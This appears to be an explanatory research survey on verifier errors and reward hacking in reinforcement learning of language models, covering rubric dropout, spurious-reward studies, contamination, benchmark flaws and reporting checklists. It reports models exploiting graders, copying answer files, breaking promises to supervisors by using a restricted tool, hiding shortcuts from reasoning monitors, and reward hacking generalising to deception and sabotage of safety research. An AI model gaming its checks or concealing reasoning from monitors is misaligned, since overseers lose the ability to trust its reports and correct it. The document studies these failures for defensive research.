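The equivalent repair for a rubric is to add a negative criterion. *Rubric Dropout* describes an earlier method, RIFL, that adds fixed, hand-written criteria penalizing known failures. Either repair covers only failures that people have already found. The same version of the judge also needs to score every rollout in a group, or GRPO will reinforce differences between versions.

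**Rubric dropout** makes a rubric harder to exploit, even when no one knows the exploit in advance. At each step, the training program randomly removes 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a summary, to satisfy a criterion about organization, then gets credit for it only when that criterion is kept. The same reduced rubric applies to every rollout in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

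| Qwen3-8B, stronger judge's score | Best during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have given a much better model than running to step 600 with dropout. The method is therefore most useful when a developer can't check often enough to find the peak. Its benefit also varied with the model, and the smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from dropping half the medical criteria.

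Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, further raised scores from the stronger judge. Neither version adds criteria missing from the rubric, such as a penalty for false claims.

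**Updating the verifier with the policy.** Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a process reward model frozen before reinforcement learning loses accuracy as training proceeds. For this reason, RLAC keeps training its critic, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* keeps training its proof verifier. Continued training works only if the labels come from a source other than the verifier, such as RLAC's validator. By Moya and colleagues' argument, a verifier retrained on its own verdicts gains no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

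### The danger of penalizing what a detector finds

If training subtracts reward whenever a monitor flags a shortcut in the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A drop in the number of shortcuts mentioned therefore doesn't prove that the model takes fewer of them.

Suppose, for example, that all eight rollouts in a GRPO group take a shortcut that the verifier accepts, and four mention it in their reasoning. If the penalty cancels the reward of those four, they get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1. None of the eight solved the problem honestly, so the update can only teach the model not to mention the shortcut.

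In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says it uses monitor findings to harden training environments but avoids training directly against the monitors, so that the model's reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Google calls monitoring of written reasoning one of its most effective techniques. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, adds that such monitoring is getting harder anyway, and that indirect training pressure may be one cause.

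Penalizing actions, as the Qwen team did, is safer because the policy usually can't take the shortcut without performing the penalized action. But the policy can still learn a shortcut that the monitor doesn't check for. It is better to remove the opportunity first, for example by blocking access to the original fix or correcting the test, because a shortcut that no longer earns reward needs no penalty. At least one detector should be kept out of the reward so that its findings remain informative.

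### When to stop, roll back or repair

Training can continue when the verifier accepts a few wrong answers, as happens with ordinary leaky tests, provided that these errors are scattered over many questions, their share is stable and the trusted check shows accuracy rising. Someone can fix the worst questions in the meantime. A developer should pause the run when accuracy falls over two consecutive checks while the verifier reward rises, or when a single behaviour starts earning reward on many unrelated questions. If reward jumps suddenly, the developer should run an extra check immediately.

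While training is paused, the developer should find the exploit by comparing early and late answers, repair the verifier, and rescore stored rollouts with it. The repaired verifier should reject the exploit and still accept the right answers that the old one accepted. Average reward will probably drop, and the developer should keep the two verifiers' reward curves separate.

Whether to continue from the current weights or roll back depends on what the policy can still do. After a plateau, it usually keeps its earlier ability and can resume learning once the rewards within a group differ again. After a collapse, it may rarely produce a right answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, GRPO alone left the model at 2.2% accuracy. At that rate, about 84% of groups of eight would contain no right answer, so rolling back is the better choice because even a perfect verifier would give the policy little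 to learn from.

The best checkpoint to return to is often earlier than the one with peak accuracy, because an exploit can spread while accuracy is still improving. The developer should look for the last checkpoint at which the behaviour was rare, and restore the optimizer's state along with the weights. In Moya and colleagues' condition, rolling back lowers q and therefore the hack bias. It doesn't remove the leakage, so resuming training with the old verifier may only postpone the same failure.

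If nobody can repair the verifier, the developer should end the run and keep the checkpoint that scored best on the trusted check. In the medical run with the full rubric, that would have meant stopping near step 240, because the next 360 steps made the policy worse.

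## Deciding whether a reported gain is real

A model can score higher on a benchmark after training without having become better at solving problems. Four causes are common:

1. The policy exploits the verifier. If a developer reports the training reward as the result, the exploit looks like progress.
2. The policy learns the expected answer format. It could already solve the problems, but the grader was missing some of its right answers.
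3. The benchmark's questions were in the model's earlier training data, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to recall the answers.
4. The same faulty grader scores both the training and the test. New questions don't help then, because the grader accepts the same kinds of wrong answer on them.

Real improvement can happen alongside any of these, so a developer has to work out how much of the gain each one explains.

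### Random rewards that raised a score

A random reward says nothing about which answers are right. Its Youden's index is zero, so by Rad and colleagues' theory it should move the policy in no consistent direction. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, report that random rewards raised one model's score by almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. (They are not the Shao and colleagues who introduced GRPO.)

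Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, and only the reward rule differed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
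| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Giving the random reward 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time also worked, though at different speeds. The gains from rewarding incorrect answers are less puzzling. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound.

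Other model families gained little. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative ones. The Qwen model's gains also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards did clearly better than the other four reward types, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

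### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gain to GRPO's clip, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. In their runs, the clip stopped reinforcing a token once its probability had risen by 20% and stopped penalizing it once the probability had fallen by 20%.

Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often, so without a clip the pushes cancel on average. With a clip, they can only push a token back down once it has passed the upper limit. If that limit is 1.2 times the starting probability, a token that starts at 2% reaches it at 2.4%, but a token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, so it never reaches the limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

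For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code in its solutions, though it can't run the code and has to make up the output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to 0.95 × 60.9 + 0.05 × 28.0, or 59.3%. This is a gain of about 10 points, nearly half the observed gain.

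Experiments on the habit support part of this account. Making the untrained model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6. When only answers without Python could earn the format reward, the gain disappeared. But incorrect rewards with the same restriction raised MATH-500 scores as much as before, so code isn't the only useful habit.

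The evidence that clipping causes the change is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards gave no gain on average, but individual runs varied enormously and some improved a lot. The researchers also avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes. Those runs were stable but made only an eighth as many updates, which alone could explain why they didn't improve. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, whereas the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

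### Answers the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. They tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each question and checking whether the models could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
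|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The MATH-500 result is hard to explain unless the model had seen the questions before.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, such as expressions with fractions and powers. Because the answers had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close answers. On problems with 5 and 10 steps, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded and right ones penalized.

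This is good evidence that random rewards don't generally teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about contamination, because long decimal calculations are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing out a solution as code, may not help with these calculations.

Contamination and clipping can also work together. A memorized answer has a high probability at each token, so clipping would favour it as it favours a common habit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which training with flawed rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

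Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have learned more than the answers to benchmark questions. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when the numbers in the questions were changed, which memorizing the original answers can't explain. It stopped writing code to solve the problems when they were retold as different stories, so its method seems to depend on familiar wording.

### Strong and receptive starting models

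Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. If a coin toss decides whether each of 16 rollouts is rewarded, a model that is right 90% of the time would have an average of 0.8 wrong answers rewarded, compared with 6.4 for a model that is right 20% of the time.

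This explains why strong models are harmed less, but it less easily explains why they improve. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are right too. Shao and colleagues make this point when they reject a simpler version of the argument.

Chen and colleagues also found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen's group concluded that the clipping bias is too small to provide a training signal, and saw gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* adds that its training questions don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed data sources, but this doesn't show whether the test questions appear there.

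The newest evidence suggests that none of these accounts is a complete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training, one from the end of the main stage and one from slightly later, after training on a more selective mix of data had begun. They then trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and tested them on newly generated word problems.

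| Source of the stored answers | Version trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The problems were new, so the later version can't have memorized their answers. Both versions trained on the same answers, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference between the versions. The later version's new data included material focused on particular tasks, so it may still have contained many problems of this type.

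In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One OLMo version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when that instruction was also removed. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use, if the prompt points towards them. This explanation describes which models respond, but doesn't establish how random updates improve their answers.

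Researchers still disagree about whether clipping is necessary, and whether training brings back particular answers or a general approach to problems. Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies they compared used different prompts, clipping settings and models. MATH-500 contamination is well established for Qwen2.5-Math, so a gain by that model on that benchmark is weak evidence for a new training method, whichever explanation is right.

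### Gains the starting model could have had without training

Part of a reported gain may come from testing the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Better answer extraction, the recommended sampling settings, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could produce much of the claimed improvement without changing any weights. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a prompt with examples to one without isn't fully fair, but a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the starting model prompted with examples.

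Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an extreme case. Wu and colleagues raised its MATH-500 score from about 51% to 72% just by removing the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. Shao and colleagues raised it from 49.4% to 68.8% by putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question. The random-reward run had reached about 70.8%. Answer formatting explains only a little of the gain from the Latin, because the share of answers the grader could read rose by just 5 points.

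To see how a developer can divide up a gain, suppose a paper reports that training with correct rewards raised a model's score from 40 to 52.

| Model | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Strict | 40 |
| Starting model | Lenient | 46 |
| Trained on format alone | Lenient | 48 |
| Trained on correct rewards | Lenient | 52 |

The lenient grader accepts correct answers in any readable form. It gives the starting model a score of 46, so 6 points of the 12-point gain came from correct answers that the strict grader had marked wrong. Training that rewards the format regardless of the answer adds another 2 points. Rewarding correct answers can therefore account for at most 4 points of the gain.

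Those 4 points could still come from recalling the benchmark, so the developer should test both trained models on a benchmark newer than the starting model. Suppose the new benchmark has 300 questions and the models score 30% and 34%. The gap is again 4 points, but its 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,000 questions, or fewer if the developer compares the two models question by question.

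Training runs can give different results even when the test set is large. In one setting of the OLMo experiment, random rewards added 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5. A developer who trained only once could have reported a gain far above the average. If the gap disappears on the new benchmark across several runs, recall is the likely explanation, unless the new questions are too hard for either model to solve.

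### Right answers by the wrong method

Even a new benchmark with an accurate answer key can overstate reasoning ability. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) examines how models reach right answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The researchers counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the reasoning that the problem was meant to test with guessing, searching or recalling a formula. One problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, then tried nearby primes until one set worked.

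Detected shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Among answers that earned credit, the share with a detected shortcut ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with no detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
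| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both overtake it when answers with shortcuts don't count.

A panel of three language models detected the shortcuts, and experts in each field labelled 300 solutions to test it. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of sound solutions. At those error rates, it would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of a model's solutions. If they made up 10%, it would flag about 21%. The test therefore doesn't show that the rates for models that take few shortcuts are lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues conclude from it that all their rates are. False alarms can be much rarer than 17%, as the 2.2% on easy problems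 shows, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

The researchers also told three strong models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems. Under the strictest prompt, reported accuracy on the hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. Accuracy counting only answers reached without shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So the prompt also suppressed some answers that the panel considered sound, which account for about 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost.

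Whether shortcuts matter depends on what the developer wants. A search may be enough for someone who needs the six primes, but a benchmark meant to measure number theory should not count it as a derivation. Similarly, if training makes a policy's answers more accurate by teaching it to guess and check, a benchmark that compares only final answers won't distinguish this from better derivations.

Some evidence suggests that correct rewards improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. On this measure, trained models beat their starting models whether they had one attempt or 1,024, and the improvement began early in training. The result depends on how accurately the reasoning was graded, which is harder than checking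 an answer.

### Faulty tasks and shared graders

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, and found that about 30% of them were faulty, a share larger than most reported gains. If the faulty tasks reject correct work, a model that doesn't game the grading can't score much above 70%, and if they accept incorrect work, a model can gain points by learning what they accept. Developers should report results on the sound tasks separately.

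Using the training verifier as the test grader can also produce a false gain. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, grading each model by the tests it trained on would have shown an 8.4-point advantage for training on the weak tests, but that advantage disappeared on unseen tasks.

Finding the worst tests doesn't have to take much work. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiment, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

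### A checklist for reporting results

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare studies and judge whether a gain is real. The table lists its items with a reason for each.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Verifier** | |
| Its name, version, extraction settings and the answer forms it covers | Two configurations of the same software can give different verdicts |
| Whether a judge marks single criteria or whole responses, and its output limit | Both can change its accuracy |
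| The test grader, separately | The same method scores differently under different graders |
| **Verifier errors** | |
| Both error rates, or J with a margin, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training | The policy's outputs change, and so can the error rates |
| Whether errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately | Verifiers with the same J can have different effects on training |
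| Results of deliberate attacks on model verifiers | A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers but accept empty ones |
| The share of invalid responses | Cut-off or unreadable responses can distort the error rates |
| **Training** | |
| An oracle reward next to the training reward | The training reward can rise while accuracy falls |
| Both the final and the best checkpoint | The best one alone hides a later collapse |
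| pass@k as well as pass@1 | A model can become more consistent while solving fewer problems |
| Several runs, or their spread | A single run may be lucky |
| No use of entropy (how varied the outputs are) as a sign of health | Entropy can fall without any improvement |
| **Evaluation** | |
| More than one model family | Of 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model |
| Runs with random and format rewards | They show how much of the gain doesn't need correct answers |
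| A benchmark newer than the model, and a contamination test | The model may remember older questions |
| Results by problem and by category | An average can hide large losses |
| **Rewards without reference answers** | |
| How often the reward is right, as well as the guessed label | The two can differ widely |
| **Data and release** | |
| Checked reference answers | A wrong one rewards the same mistake every time |
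| Training examples from other models, filtered by a correct check | A policy can pick up hacking from them |
| The verdicts and the code | Other researchers can then regrade the results |

Average accuracy can rise while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 10% of the time. After training, it always gets the first right and never the second. Its average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 30% to 50%, but its pass@16 falls from about 91% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

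The item on guessed labels applies when developers use the policy's own majority answer as the reference. In another cited study, only 37% of those majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they still correctly receive zero. Reporting only the 37% would make the rewards look much less accurate than they were. Later in training, the average reward can make them look more accurate than they are. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

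The filtering item is based on the experiment in which two Qwen models began hacking after training on examples from other models, even though only 1.2% of those examples contained hacking.

*Spurious Rewards* also recommends control runs with random or otherwise uninformative rewards. Each extra run adds to the compute bill, so a developer with a small budget should first regrade the starting model's answers leniently and test it with several prompts. These checks aren't in the protocol, but they require no training and could explain half the gain in the invented example. The next most useful control is a format-reward run, followed by random rewards over several seeds.

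## Why verifiers have become a research subject of their own

Researchers knew that a reward could be wrong long before anyone trained reasoning models with answer checkers. For years they treated this as a general problem of reinforcement learning, and it was only in 2025 and 2026 that many began to measure and fix the errors of particular verifiers.

### An early theory of wrong rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a general form. Every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

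observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The same formula also describes a badly specified goal, such as the score in a boat-racing game where an agent circled in a lagoon hitting targets and lost every race.

Their first theorem is that no agent can reliably do well without some assumption about C. For example, every observed reward might be true in one world, while in another the true reward is always 1 minus the observed one. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100, so an agent that earns 90 in the first earns only 10 in the second. Moya and colleagues' proof about training monitors uses much the same argument, with two specifications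 that produce the same training record.

The 2017 paper's remedies also resemble current ones. An agent can do better if the designers guarantee that the rewards in some states are correct, or if it gets information about a state from another source, which is the kind of information today's audits supply.

The theory attracted modest attention, with the Scopus database listing 42 citations of the conference version by Everitt and colleagues. When RLVR spread, many developers assumed that rule-based checking had solved the problem. For example, Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper on PRIME, a 2025 method that derives step rewards from outcome labels, called exact matching unhackable.

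### From trust to measurement

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in its scoring code. It found that the models could tell that users didn't want this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces one of METR's tests. The model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

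The research literature grew quickly after that. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites 81 works, 73 of which are dated 2025 or 2026 in its reference list. Ten appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and eleven at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, two of the field's main venues. The dates partly reflect the survey's scope, since few people trained language models on automatic checks before 2024. Some of the 81 works also deal with neighbouring topics. The survey describes a field in which theorists, software auditors and people who study hacking rarely cite one another.

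Companies and universities have released verifiers, including xVerify, TinyV and CompassVerifier. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort at Salesforce that used 2.5 million training examples, about 16 times as many as TinyV's developers used, covering five kinds of evaluation task.

Other groups built tests for reward hacking. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. According to Gupta and Joshi, hardening the graders in that work cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares ways of catching agents that hard-code test answers or edit the tests. An LLM judge caught the clear cases well, and extra hidden tests improved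 detection little.

Benchmarks need the same scrutiny. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws drawn from past incidents and describes a system that uses coding agents to look for them. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that evaluators increasingly have to think about loopholes in their tasks.

### Full marks for a wrong number

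Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, examined its own verifiers in September 2026. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 603 programs to grade office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. All 603 passed the usual sanity check of giving the reference answers full marks.

The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 grading programs failed the corrupted version, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because each program averaged many separate checks. If a memo has 50 equally weighted checks and one of them covers the headline figure, getting that figure wrong lowers the score by 2%.

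Such programs rejected a corrupted document in none of 38 tries, so their true rejection rate is probably below 8%. Shi and colleagues recommend testing any verifier on deliberately corrupted key values before using it, and requiring an output to get the central facts right to pass. Their LLM judge was also inconsistent, giving three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

### The Qwen team's argument

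*The Verification Horizon* offers a general explanation for why developers keep running into such failures. It argues that a good verifier must use few enough resources to run during training, be faithful to what people want, and be robust, meaning that its verdicts stay reliable while a policy trains against it. The Qwen team argues that each common choice of verifier lacks one of these properties.

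| Verifier | Cheap enough | Faithful to intent | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team then argues that people can't fully say what they want in advance, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see work that violates it. Training makes this worse because it rewards the policy for exploiting whatever the verifier leaves out. At some point the verifier either starts rewarding bad work or accepts nearly everything and no longer provides a useful training signal. The team concludes that no fixed reward remains effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier.

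The team's experience with coding agents fits this account. Rogero describes how agents in an earlier Qwen project looked for other commands after the developers blocked certain actions on GitHub. The team has since tried verifiers that operate a web page in a browser, learn from users' reactions, or send an agent to inspect a whole codebase. These match people's intentions more closely, but they rely more on open-ended judgment and are harder to verify mechanically.

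Parts of the argument are overstated. *The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking inevitable and cites Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem shows only that hacking is possible. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for every program. But a developer doesn't need to decide it for every program, and can require a proof along with the code.

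The table also makes human experts look more reliable than the evidence supports. In an old experiment that Rogero recounts, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that a human observer thought the claw had grabbed it. If people can be fooled too, the case for rebuilding is stronger, but it is less clear who should supply the corrections.

Retraining a verifier can also go wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists among the causes of hacking that the evaluator and policy adapt together, because they can end up with the same blind spots. This is another reason to have an outside check, such as RLAC's validator, during retraining.

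### Where checking stays easier than solving

For many problems, checking a solution is still easier than finding one, although the Qwen team says this is reversing for coding agents. Finding the two large prime factors of a number can take an enormous amount of computation, whereas checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication and two quick tests that the factors are prime. A stronger policy has no new way to get a wrong pair past the multiplication. Lean's kernel likewise applies the same rules to every proof, however capable the system that wrote it.

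Gupta and Joshi report a training method in which a program translates the policy's most common answer into a Lean statement, and the answer is rewarded if a prover can prove the statement. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, presumably because some translations were faulty. Even so, one model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

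Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 conference, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code, where correctness is easy to check, with limited progress in tasks such as research planning. The Qwen team counts code among the hard cases, probably because it has different tasks in mind. A short exercise with stated inputs and outputs resembles the multiplication example, but a request for a new feature in a large project leaves out most of what its maintainers expect.

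The claim that no fixed reward lasts is therefore too broad. A fixed check can stay reliable if it captures the whole task, as multiplication does for factoring. The policy will still stop learning once it solves every problem, but the developer then needs harder problems, not a new verifier. The Qwen team's advice is sound where the check captures only part of the task.

### Reward misspecification under a new name?

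A sceptic could say that none of this needs a separate field. Everitt and colleagues already counted a badly specified game score as a corrupt reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues treat human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards as one problem, and define the same quantity for all three:

proxy gap = true objective − proxy reward

They argue that this gap causes the instability, whatever the source of the reward. On that view, "verifier error" is just a new term for reward misspecification.

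The objection is largely right in theory, but nobody can compute the gap between the proxy and the true objective, because the true objective includes everything the developer wants. Verifier researchers ask narrower questions, such as whether an answer matches the reference or meets a given criterion. They can answer these questions, so they can measure error rates and identify which component is at fault.

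Scale's office tasks show why that is useful. Its judge gave a financial memo known to be perfect a score of 0.5. Shi and colleagues found that the judge had received the memo's text without its charts. When they added a model that could read images, the score rose to 0.98 with the same grading criteria. The 13 programs that detected a wrong headline number had the opposite fault. Their checks worked, but the mistake carried so little weight that it barely lowered the score, so a more accurate check wouldn't have helped.

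*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two faults separately for the same reason, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge fixes only the first. Shi and colleagues also distinguish a weak rubric from a cheating agent. One of their agents opened the answer file and copied it into two financial reports. The record of its actions proves that it cheated, which a high score under a weak rubric would not do.

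The reply works only after someone has decided what counts as right, and it doesn't make the older theory obsolete. Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO, and they suggest starting from corrupted-reward theory. Moya and colleagues' growth condition fills part of that gap, for a fixed verifier and idealized updates.

### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

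A faulty verifier may also change how a model behaves on tasks that the verifier never graded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Rogero's summary, learning reward hacking sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed it.

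The same research found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable. A model that exploits the reward is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. Models fine-tuned on examples of minor hacks also hacked more in tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. The paper's conclusions are cautious, partly because the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

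### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking. Their shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of a narrow habit.

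Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a poor test, because a model might disbelieve it or suspect an evaluation. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards some behaviour and the developer wants the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies:

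grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the developer opposes it − rate when their preferences are reversed

What the grader rewards must conflict with what the developer wants, because a model that learned only that the grader rewards a certain coding style might adopt it after inferring that users like it too. The documents also describe only what people prefer and what graders reward, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

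To test the measure, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps always matched the party the model had been trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool.

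| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the two gaps. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the extra fine-tuning, so the documents didn't make it much less honest. It did become honest when it learned that honesty earned the reward.

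Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. The grader's influence grew during training on average across 14 evaluations, though the amount varied between them. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other.

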